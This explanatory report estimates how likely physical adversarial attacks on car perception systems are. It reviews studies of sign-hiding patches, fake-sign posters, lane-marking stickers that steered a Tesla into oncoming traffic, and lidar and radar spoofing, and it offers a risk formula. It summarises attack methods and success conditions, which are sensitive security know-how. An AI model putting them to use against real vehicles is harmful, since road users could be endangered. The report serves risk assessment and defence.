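# Estimating the likelihood of adversarial attacks on automotive perception systems

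## What it means to estimate the likelihood of an attack

An adversarial attack on a car's perception system is a deliberate change to what the car's sensors pick up, intended to make the perception software give a wrong output. For example, the software may miss a stop sign or detect a bend in a straight lane. Researchers have shown such attacks on printed signs since about 2017. Car makers, regulators and insurers want to know how likely these attacks are outside the laboratory. That question covers several quantities with different units and very different evidence behind them, and much of the work of estimating is keeping them separate.

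### From camera image to steering and brakes

A vehicle's perception system consists of the sensors and software it uses to detect objects, signs and lanes. It relies mainly on cameras for signs and lane markings. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Makers combine these sensors differently. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), Tesla's current cars have 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, while Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

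Gupta and Passerone describe a perception system with four stages. Sensors capture images and other measurements. A processing stage filters, synchronises and calibrates this data, and sometimes merges data from several sensors. Machine-learning models then detect and classify objects. The last stage sends the rest of the car a list of these objects with their positions, speeds and labels.

Most of the problems arise in the third stage. Nearly all computer vision now relies on convolutional neural networks, according to *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report for two European Union bodies. Such a network passes an image through layers of small filters, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge or a dark area. It learns the filters from labelled examples, so engineers don't write them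 by hand. A detector built this way gives each object it finds a surrounding box, a label ("stop sign") and a confidence score. For lanes, a network can instead label the image pixel by pixel, and other software then derives the lane's edges from the marked pixels. A tracker links detections from one video frame to the next and predicts where each object will be, so the system can keep track of a sign even if the detector misses it for a frame or two.

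Planning software uses these objects and lanes to work out a path, which control software follows by setting throttle, steering and brakes. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of perception attacks, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that each module relies on correct output from the one before it. An early error can therefore affect braking. In many cars, though, the software only shows the traffic sign on the dashboard, perhaps with a warning, and a human does the driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use windscreen cameras to read signs.

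### Kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls these evasion attacks, meaning that the attacker changes only the input the model receives in use, not the training data or the trained model. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixel values, which on a real car would mean intercepting the data between the camera and the computer. In a physical attack, the attacker alters something on the road that the camera then records. The usual tool is a patch, a printed pattern placed on a sign, a vehicle or the road surface.

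Physical attacks need less access, but the pattern has to keep working as the distance, viewing angle and light change, and despite the limits of the camera. NIST adds that a detector is harder to fool than a network that only classifies a cropped image, because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker knows its internal workings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them and can at most feed the model inputs and observe its outputs. Because the software in commercial cars is closed, the practical route is a transfer attack, in which the attacker designs the pattern on a publicly available model and hopes it also works on the car's model. Wang, Xie and colleagues treat this as the most realistic threat to cars on sale. Many published success rates come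 from white-box tests, in which the attacker has more information than most real attackers would.

A hiding attack prevents the system from detecting a real object or sign, so the car may fail to stop when it should. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object or sign that is not there, which may cause the car to stop unnecessarily.

### The example: a patch on a stop sign

The same example illustrates all the methods. Someone sticks a printed patch on a stop sign at a road junction to hide the sign from the driver-assistance cameras of passing cars. This is a physical hiding attack. It is also black-box and depends on transfer, because the attacker has never seen the cars' software. A car approaches at 30 mph, and its forward camera feeds a sign-reading function that should show a stop symbol on the dashboard. The driver remains in charge and still sees a red octagon with something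 stuck on it. In a variant, used where the difference matters, the car also brakes for stop signs by itself.

### Five questions in place of one

"How likely is an attack?" comes apart into five questions. How often does someone try? How many vehicles meet each attempt? How often does the vehicle function as a whole go wrong when one does? How often does nobody and nothing correct the error? And how often does harm follow? Multiplied together, the answers give an expected number of harmful events per year:

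H = A × E × S × U × C

| Factor | Unit | For the patched stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| A, attempt rate | attempts per year, in a stated area or fleet | patches put on stop signs in one city in a year |
| E, exposure | vehicle encounters per attempt | cars with the camera function that pass before someone removes the patch |
| S, system-level success | probability per encounter | the stop symbol never appears |
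| U, no correction | probability per system failure | the driver does not stop anyway, and no stored map supplies the sign |
| C, harm | probability per uncorrected failure | the car hits something or someone in the junction |

Only the last three factors are probabilities. The attempt rate is a frequency and can exceed one, and the exposure is a count. Each factor is also conditional on those before it. For instance, U is the rate at which drivers run a stop sign that their dashboard has just failed to show, rather than the rate for drivers in general. Some of these drivers may have come to rely on the dashboard.

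An example with invented numbers shows how the units cancel. The example assumes three attempts a year in a city, 1,000 encounters per attempt, a 2% chance that the display fails, a 1% chance that the driver then fails to stop, and a 5% chance that a collision follows. The product is 0.03 harmful events a year, or about one every 33 years. An error of a factor of ten in any of these numbers changes the result by the same factor.

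The multiplication also doesn't show that encounters with the same patch are not independent. Cars of the same model run the same software, so they will tend to fail together or not at all. This doesn't change the expected number, but it changes the spread around it, so two cities with the same H could have very different outcomes in a given year.

Terrorism research used a similar approach earlier. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* measures threat as the annual probability of an attack and vulnerability as the probability of damage given an attack, then combines both with the size of the consequences to get expected annual consequences. *Danger Zone*, a review from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, covered more than 60 works on terrorism risk and found that the literature centres on the same three components. In information security, *Fixing NIST 800-30* from the FAIR Institute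 explains that the American government's guide to risk assessment separates the likelihood that someone starts an attack from the likelihood that the attack does damage. The factor E has no obvious counterpart in either field's scheme. An attack on a stadium has one target, whereas every car that drives past a patch encounters it until someone takes it down.

### What a 90% success rate leaves out

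If a paper reports that a patch hides a stop sign with 90% success, that figure is evidence only about S, and usually about only part of it. Most papers measure model-level success, which is the share of single frames or images on which the neural network gives the wrong output. S concerns system-level success, which means that the display, steering or braking goes wrong.

A car travelling at 30 mph covers the stretch from 45 to 15 metres before a sign in a little over two seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 67 frames. If a tracker drops an object only after 60 missed frames in a row, an attack that hides the sign must succeed in 60 consecutive frames. With 90% success per frame, and each frame independent of the last, the chance of succeeding throughout a given run of 60 is about 0.2%. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) reports that a hiding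 attack needs a per-frame success rate above 98% to defeat such a tracker. Real frames are not independent, since the same patch in the same light tends to give the same result, so a 90% per-frame rate means only that the true chance lies somewhere between 0.2% and 90%. The same paper also presents an attack that misleads the tracker's prediction, which needed only two or three fooled frames on average.

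Wang, Xie and colleagues observed that commercial sign readers commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. This makes a hiding attack even harder, because it has to succeed at every moment when a detection could register, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once.

Distance matters as well. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed patched stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often four detectors detected them, and used those rates in a simulation of a self-driving car. The most effective patch had a 71% success rate against the detection network. The car did not run the stop line in any of its 30 drives, ten each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph.

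The 71% is a simple average of how often the detector missed the patched sign in each of nine distance bands. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, it could not detect the unpatched sign either. Averaged the same way, the unpatched sign went undetected 66% of the time, so the patch added about five percentage points.

The zero also needs careful interpretation, because the simulation dropped detections at random according to the measured rates. This comes close to assuming that frames are independent, which favours the tracker. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to take the whole vehicle into account, the rate of stop-line violations rose by around 70%. A low S for one year's attacks is therefore weak evidence of a low S for the next year's.

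### Feasibility, probability and risk

The car industry mostly rates how easy an attack would be, rather than how likely it is. Its cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles* (2021), calls this attack feasibility, defined as "the ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions". Analysts can derive it from attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. The lower the score, the more feasible the attack, as *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) notes.

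None of those five items concerns whether anybody wants to carry out the attack. Scratching a parked car takes a key and ten seconds, so its feasibility is very high, yet most parked cars go unscratched on most nights. Feasibility may well influence the attempt rate, since people try easy things more often than hard ones, and it overlaps with S, but it is not the same as either.

Some in the industry regard this as an advantage. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, argues that attackers choose the path of least effort rather than acting at random, so a security rating should measure how much effort an attack takes. That fairly describes one determined attacker choosing among several routes into a car. The argument is less persuasive for a whole fleet over a year, because insurers can price burglary risk even though burglars don't act at random either.

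Risk is a third quantity because it also accounts for how bad the outcome would be. RAND's version has units, such as expected deaths per year. Under ISO/SAE 21434, risk is a whole number from 1 to 5 that analysts derive from impact and feasibility ratings. A 4 therefore ranks above a 2 but does not mean twice the risk, and analysts cannot convert either number into accidents per year.

Feasibility and likelihood are easily confused. In a worked example, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates the feasibility of an attack path as high, then calls the same rating the path's "likelihood" and arrives at a risk value of 4. This does little harm in a ranking exercise, but it does considerable harm if someone later reads "high likelihood" as a forecast and uses it in place of A or S.

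### Who needs the estimate

The manufacturer has to decide what to do about a risk. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists the choices under the standard: remove the source of the risk, reduce it with countermeasures, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. For the patched sign, the decision might be whether to check the camera against a stored map. A ranking is often enough for such decisions, provided it puts the right items at the top.

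A camera supplier can test its own detector against patches, but it sees less of the attack chain because the car maker decides how the dashboard warns the driver and whether the brakes respond. ISO/SAE 21434 has a clause on dividing responsibilities between customer and supplier. The attack success rate that a supplier measures is useful to the car maker only if the test conditions are included.

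Approval authorities decide whether a vehicle type may go on sale. Under UN Regulation No. 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, they look at how the manufacturer has assessed and handled its risks. In slides for General Motors, Mackay (2021) called ISO/SAE 21434 "a safe attestation option" and noted that a draft interpretation document mapped the regulation's requirements to that standard. Authorities are therefore likely to receive a feasibility rating rather than a frequency.

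A feasibility rating is of little use to an insurer, which needs H multiplied by the average loss, in money per year, to set a premium. The insurer also needs to know how many claims could arrive at once. If an adversarial patch works on one car model, the number of cars running that model's software may matter to the insurer as much as the average loss. RAND's monograph drew on an event model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers and reinsurers, with separate settings for higher and lower threat.

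## Evidence from attacks on traffic sign and object detection

In 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry printed stop-sign posters that a neural network failed to detect. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that hid real signs from a detector, and posters that made it detect a sign where there was none. Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022) developed both kinds of attack further. According to the summary by Wang, Xie and colleagues, the reported success rates for hiding signs were 63.5% (Eykholt), 60.5% (Zhao) and 98.8% (Jia) on the detectors used to design the attacks. On other detectors, the rates were 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%.

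Almost all of these numbers come from tests on research models. Before 2025, only two groups using patches or posters had tried their attack on a real car. Each used one car model and ran each test once, and Jia's group did not say which car it used.

### Thirty combinations on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks on four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They presented the results in February 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. The four cars come from a list of five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers do not say which car gave which result. One car reads only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs and one reads both, so there were five sign-reading functions to attack.

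None of the original groups had released its code, so the team rebuilt the hiding attacks of 2018, 2019 and 2022 from the papers, with advice from those groups. Two of the rebuilt attacks came within three percentage points of the published rates, and the 2019 attack exceeded its published rate (84.5% against 60.5%). The team designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions give 30 combinations.

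The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a driver approached the patched sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to show the sign to the driver when it should have, so the results are system-level. The signs were there only for the test, so the car could not have got them from a stored map.

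Without patches, every car showed the sign in every run. With patches, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The two that worked, one version of the 2018 attack and one of the 2019 attack, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. That car still read the patched speed limit signs. The 2022 attack, which had the best published record, did not work on any of the four cars.

Two successes in 30 give a rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. The 51.6% comes from model-level tests on research detectors, while the 6.67% covers complete approaches by commercial cars, so the difference reflects both a change of target and a stricter definition of success.

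Two of the 12 combinations involving the patched stop sign worked, or 17%, so the 6.67% average is the wrong figure for that attack. Both successes were among the six combinations tried on one car, and none of the six tried on the other car worked. An attacker who chose a pattern blindly would have faced roughly those odds, but one who rented the susceptible car and tried all six patterns would have found two that worked every time. The whole test programme took little more than two hours per car.

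Three successes in three runs don't establish a success rate of 100%, because a patch that works half the time will succeed in all three runs in one test out of eight. Similarly, a patch that works one time in five will fail all three about half the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more runs would probably have changed little, because the outcome never varied within a combination and each approach already gave the car many chances to detect the sign. The consistent outcomes give this argument some support, since at least a few of the 30 combinations should have shown mixed results if many of the patches worked intermittently. The uncertainty around 2 of 30 is still wide.

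The paper estimates that its results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate counts the sales of all five listed brands, though only four took part, and assumes that every model of a brand reads signs the way the tested model does. The figure is a market share of brands, and is weak evidence of how many individual cars would have behaved like the four tested.

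### What a remembered sign does to the odds

To find out why the attacks did so poorly, Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car, held up an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign after 60 seconds. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and the stop symbol stayed on until then. The researchers call this spatial memorization. A typical tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

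With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten such moments on the way to the sign and the results are independent. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of success at each moment then succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack with only a 10% chance at each moment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, because it fails overall only if it fails all ten times.

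The size of this contrast depends on the ten moments being independent. If all ten always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Most real approaches should fall between these two extremes.

The paper turns the reasoning into two measures that researchers can calculate from ordinary frame-by-frame tests. Let *d* be the distance over which the detector can read the unpatched sign, *v* the speed of the car, and *t* the shortest time in which the car can commit a sign to memory. The approach then contains *m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*) moments. If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the attack's success rates in *n* equal distance bands, the estimated system-level success rates are:

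SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*) for a hiding attack

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)]^(*m*/*n*) for an appearing attack

When both attacks have the same success rate in each band, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA, because a hiding attack must succeed at every moment and an appearing attack needs to succeed at only one. With five moments and a 50% chance of success at each, for example, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%.

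Wang, Xie and colleagues then reprinted the three earlier hiding attacks, tested them outdoors on research detectors at up to 30 metres, and applied the new measure. The transfer columns show averages over six detectors that the attacks' designers had not used.

| Hiding attack | White-box, average of frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average of frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
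| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A single weak distance band accounts for most of the loss in an attack's overall success. In the white-box test, the 2018 attack worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the car gets a clear view of the sign. The 2019 attack did better overall because it still succeeded 56.6% of the time in its worst band.

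The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of hiding and appearing attacks. Zhao's hiding attack was about three times as successful as the appearing attack from the same paper when measured on single frames in the white-box test. The appearing attack scored higher on the new measures, by 87.6% to 45.1%, and by 64.2% to 12.4% under transfer.

These revised rates depend heavily on *t*, for which the test gave only an upper bound. The cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, so *t* is at most about a second. The paper averages over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. At 30 mph a car covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. A patch with 90% success throughout would hide the sign in 79% of approaches if *t* is one second, but in fewer than 1% if *t* is 0.05 seconds. The example with ten moments corresponds to a *t* of about 0.22 seconds.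 A SysHA figure is therefore a rough correction that can show a frame average is too high, but it is much less useful as a value for S, the system-level success rate per encounter.

Much of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% could come from the stricter definition of success rather than any special robustness in commercial software, because on research detectors alone the stricter measure lowers the average transfer rate from 39.1% to 12.6%. The low speed probably contributed too. At 5 mph the car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, which gives it six times as many chances to register the sign as at 30 mph. Hiding a sign was therefore harder on that roof than it would be on a road, and 6.67% may be too low for normal traffic.

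Memory also doesn't explain which of the four cars the patches fooled. The only car without it resisted all six patches, while the car that two patches fooled has it. Some other property of that car's stop-sign detector must explain the result, and nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect it.

### The 2023 precursor

The same research group had already found in simulated drives that attacks could fool the detector but fail against the vehicle, because a tracker was enough to defeat them. Wang, Luo and colleagues presented those results in 2023 at ICCV, a computer vision conference. The memory in commercial cars provides the same kind of protection for longer.

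Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute the failure of those attacks largely to designers ignoring physical properties of the vehicle, such as its braking limits, steering rate and camera position. Attackers can correct this, as the improved attacks in the 2023 study showed. The taxonomy also indicates that the evidence is thin. A broad database search returned 9,748 papers, of which the reviewers kept 21 in which researchers manipulated the car's surroundings and measured a failure of the vehicle.

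### Signs that are not there

If memory works as described, appearing attacks should do far better on real cars than hiding attacks. The 2025 car tests covered only hiding attacks. In November 2025, Ma, Wang and colleagues reported tests of appearing attacks in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used a model that generates images from written descriptions to make posters that look like graffiti or advertising to a person but like a traffic sign to a detector.

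The team tested the posters on two production cars from leading brands. One car was shown a poster meant to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and the other was shown one meant to pass for a children-crossing sign. Each car drove past ten times per scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the driver took the car away from the site to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the displays in 97% of runs.

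Most of the large difference between this rate and the 6.67% reported nine months earlier may come from the type of attack. The attack in one study had to overcome the car's memory, while the attack in the other benefited from it. The signs and methods also differed, so the two rates do not form a trend. Ma and colleagues note that two systems and two sign types are a narrow basis for general claims.

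In outdoor tests on a research detector, at distances up to 30 metres, the posters succeeded in 83.3% of frames overall. The imitation speed limit sign worked in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The imitation stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that memory would raise even the night-time rate to 100% for a whole system. They infer this from the earlier work on commercial cars, since their own car tests took place on a sunny afternoon.

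Ma and colleagues also tested the imitation stop sign in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for it in all ten runs. Three rival posters produced no stops, including the one from Zhao's group, although Zhao's appearing attack scores 87.6% on SysAA. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the simulated car recognising the older poster only at a range too short for the detection to affect its driving. Both results are system-level, but a dashboard symbol can still appear in the last few metres, whereas braking has to begin earlier. Anyone estimating S therefore needs to state which function the estimate concerns.

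Two other results affect the factors around S. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the new poster for a real sign and 41% thought it likely to occur in daily life. Most people therefore found it somewhat odd, which could shorten the time before somebody reports it. The team also tried three programs that search images for patches and remove them. The most effective lowered the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With another, the detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but the attack's success rate was 83%.

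This evidence suggests that false signs are a more reliable attack on current sign-recognition systems than patches that hide stop signs, and that the main danger is unnecessary braking in cars that act on the signs they read. It does not provide a rate for the patch attack.

### Vehicles, pedestrians and other sensors

A car's software cannot store a detected vehicle or pedestrian in quite the way it stores a sign, because vehicles and pedestrians may move. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied a vehicle-detection failure that can occur without a printed pattern. They started from 16 documented incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause, but the researchers suspected that the flashing lights also affected detection.

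Researchers fitted emergency lights to an ordinary car, filmed it with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran the videos through four open-source object detectors. In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, the scores of three detectors at times fell below 0.4. One detector's score was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

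The cause was flare from the lamps in the image. In a recording from another of the cameras, detection confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, matching the rhythm measured by a light sensor pointed at the lamp. Darkness made the problem worse, and three tracking programs failed to bridge the gaps in detection. The effect also varied with the lamp. With blue lights, one detector still found the car in 90% of frames at a strict confidence threshold of 0.9, but with red and blue lights its confidence was below 0.4 in a fifth of frames.

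Feldman and colleagues tested commercial cameras with non-commercial detectors, so their result applies to detection models rather than whole cars, although the abstract describes an assessment of seven commercial systems. They had no access to Tesla's software and warn that their findings may not match the technical causes of the crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that its reward programme for reported flaws does not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

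The finding means an attacker would need less knowledge, since anyone can buy such lamps online and use them without studying a model. But nobody staged the 16 crashes, so they belong in accident statistics and can't be used to estimate how often people attempt attacks.

Attackers can also target lidar and radar. Of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, 17 concern cameras, 17 lidar, seven radar and seven the fusion of several sensors. Attackers can send laser pulses or electromagnetic interference into a lidar to create false points, or place an object whose shape misleads the detector. They can also use radio signals to make a radar detect a nonexistent obstacle or miss a real vehicle.

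The review finds that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while most work on lidar and radar assumes an attacker with inside knowledge. When attacks on lidar and cameras have similarly high success rates, the lidar attacker therefore often knows more about the system and needs special equipment near the road. Only 15 of the 48 studies reviewed include real-world tests.

Car makers combine sensors partly so that one can correct another. Sixteen of the 48 papers recommend this defence, but according to Khan and colleagues, none of the sixteen offers evidence that the fusion software would withstand the attack in question. Even fewer studies coordinate attacks on several sensors; the review names four.

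Khan and colleagues simulated a phantom pedestrian to show that fusion can fail. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. When both sensors detect the same false object, their redundancy helps the attacker. But the simulation assumes that the attacker can produce both signals. On a road, someone 10 to 100 metres away would have to align them to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, get an infrared beam past the camera's filter, and time the laser pulses precisely. Khan and colleagues do not claim that this is feasible in all conditions. Their result describes what happens after an attacker completes this very difficult step, so an estimate of S would have to include the chance of completing it.

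Sensor fusion does little to protect against attacks that put patches on a stop sign, because lidar and radar can detect a plate on a post but the system relies on the camera to read the word printed on it.

### Robots and end-to-end driving

Tests on physical hardware can seem more representative of road driving than they are. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, March 2026) compared several kinds of attack on small wheeled robots that follow a track by camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each attack had ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. The main measure was how far the steering value moved from its normal average.

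Nguyen and colleagues show that attacks can affect the controls of a physical machine, in this case a robot. Overwriting the steering commands moved the robot's steering value by 0.72, and altering the camera pixels with an iterative method moved it by 0.42. Both attacks require existing access to the robot's computer. The pixel attack also ran on that computer and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so part of its effect may have come from overload. The only attack an outsider could carry out was projecting false lane lines onto the floor, which moved the steering value by 0.27. A robot's steering value does not convert into a probability that a car leaves its lane, and there is separate evidence on lane keeping.

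In end-to-end driving, a single network turns sensor input directly into driving commands. There may be no separate detection stage in which to count missed signs, so an attack can only be scored by its effect on the driving. *AD²* (2026) measured this effect in closed-loop tests in the driving simulator CARLA, where the car's actions determined what it saw next. Interfering with the camera signal in only some of the frames degraded the driving significantly. A sign reader with a memory can recover from a hiding attack after one clear view of the sign, but this result provides no evidence of a similar safety margin in end-to-end systems.

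In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker's car drives in front of the victim's car and displays a series of patches that steer the victim's car towards a destination the attacker chooses. The attack worked in the CARLA simulator and on a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle. The study did not use a production car, so it does not provide a value of S for cars on sale.

### Six facts to extract from a study

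Before using a success rate in an estimate, the reader needs to know the target, the attacker's knowledge, the distance, the speed, the number of trials and the level of the result.

An attack's success can depend almost entirely on knowledge of the target model. When Ma and colleagues tested Zhao's appearing attack on simulated images, it fooled the detector it was designed on in 98.6% of cases, but seven other detectors in an average of about 5%.

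Distance and speed matter together, because a car can use a detection only while it still has room to react. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, therefore judge stop-sign detection against the stopping distance. With speed *s* in km/h, reaction time *r* in seconds and road friction *f*, they calculate it in metres as

stopping distance = *s* × *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

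At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. A patch that hides a sign until the car is 35 metres away would leave enough room to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one. At 5 mph, the speed of the 2025 test on commercial cars, the dry stopping distance is under three metres. Vassilev and colleagues also found that poor light, from fog or a low sun, weakened detection more than any other condition they tried, so a rate measured on a sunny afternoon may not apply in poor light, even at the right distance.

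The number of trials should be the number of separate approaches, because the frames in a video of one approach are not independent. A hundred such frames are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

| Fact | What to look for | What would fit the patched stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target | research detector, commercial camera or complete car, and which function | the stop-sign display of car models common in the city |
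| Attacker knowledge | white-box, or transfer from another model | transfer, with or without a chance to try patterns on a rented car |
| Distance | success rate in each band, with the rate for an unpatched sign beside it | from the first readable view to the stopping distance, and on to the sign for the display |
| Speed | speed of the car during the test, or the speed in the simulation | about 30 mph |
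| Number of trials | separate approaches for each car and patch | enough to tell a patch that always works from one that works half the time |
| Level of result | frame, track, display, steering or braking | no stop symbol at any point in the approach |

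## Evidence from attacks on lane recognition

Lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road. It depends on the camera the whole time, whereas a sign reader may need only one clear view of each sign. An attack on lane centering therefore has to work over many frames in a row, and researchers often measure the result in metres of sideways movement.

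### From lane lines to steering

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical system works. The software crops each camera frame to the road surface, a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines, and a curve-fitting step draws a smooth curve through each set of points. The controller then calculates the steering angle that best follows the path midway between the two curves. The car can turn the steering wheel only by a limited amount at a time, which was 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second in the system the paper studied.

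Because of this limit, a single misread frame has almost no effect. The next frame arrives a twentieth of a second later, and the wheel can turn by at most 1.25 degrees in that time. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres.

The effect grows quickly if the error continues. Suppose every frame turns the wheel by another 1.25 degrees and the car responds instantly. In the second frame the wheel has turned twice as far and the car is already drifting, so it moves 1.2 millimetres sideways. In frame *k* it moves 0.3 × *k*² millimetres, and the total after *n* frames is

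sideways movement = 0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + *n*²)

This comes to about 12 centimetres after half a second (ten frames) and 86 centimetres after one second (twenty frames). These are upper limits, but they show why an attack has to mislead the software for most of a second and why it can then move the car a long way.

In normal driving, the system corrects its own errors. If the car drifts to the right, the next frame shows it off centre and the controller steers back. During an attack, the same correction steers the car towards a false centre. Some commercial cars store a detected sign until they have passed it, but a stored lane is less useful because the road ahead keeps changing. Many lane networks use information from earlier frames to steady their output, which helps against a single bad frame but may prolong an error that lasts for many frames.

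### Stickers at a crossroads

According to Sato and colleagues, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) was the only earlier study of such attacks on a production lane-centering system. The lab tested a Tesla Model S running software version 2018.6.1. A software flaw had given the team full access to the car's driver-assistance computer, so they could feed images to the lane-recognition network and read its output.

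Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a real lane line from a Tesla's lane recognition. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but a driver would have noticed even the smallest change that worked. The lab concluded that the lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

They then created a false line by putting a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. The car, which was steering itself, treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. A detector that can recognise a worn or half-hidden line may also detect a line where there are only a few marks. As with traffic signs, it was easier to add something false than to hide something real.

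Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. In the reply, which Tencent Keen Security Lab published in full, Tesla did not dispute that the stickers misled the car. Its argument concerns the factor U, the chance that nobody corrects the error, but Tesla gave no figures for how often drivers correct it. Tesla also said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report. This is weak evidence of a low attempt rate, since Tesla did not explain how it would recognise a lane departure caused by stickers.

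InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes Tesla as saying that the work took extraordinary time, effort and skill but did not qualify for its bug bounty programme. Tesla gave Feldman and colleagues a similar answer about the programme in 2025.

In 2021, Jing, Tang and colleagues published *Too Good to Be Safe*, a fuller account of research on the same car model and software version. Several of them worked at Keen Lab, so this is not an independent replication. They used the access to the car's computer to search automatically for markings that a person would hardly notice but the network would detect as a clear lane. In five camera images, two of which showed the same place in different light, the best markings were 1 to 5 centimetres wide and about a metre long. The network also detected real stickers on the ground at distances of 3 to 15 metres,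 in bright and dark conditions.

In the driving test, Jing and colleagues placed markings at a crossroads and let the car steer itself across at an average of more than 40 km/h. The car moved 5.1 metres sideways and continued in the oncoming lane. System-level results on production cars are rare in this field, but this one comes from a single crossroads and does not include a success rate.

Jing and colleagues call their attack black-box, but they could read the network's output for every marking they tried, which an ordinary owner cannot do. Tesla later closed the flaw that gave them this access, in a 2018 software release. Without that access, an attacker would have to put down stickers, drive past and try again, a method the paper describes as very laborious.

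The test is also relevant to Tesla's argument about drivers. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres in 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's average reaction time. Many crossroads are narrower than that, so an average driver might not take over until the car was already in the wrong lane.

### The dirty road patch

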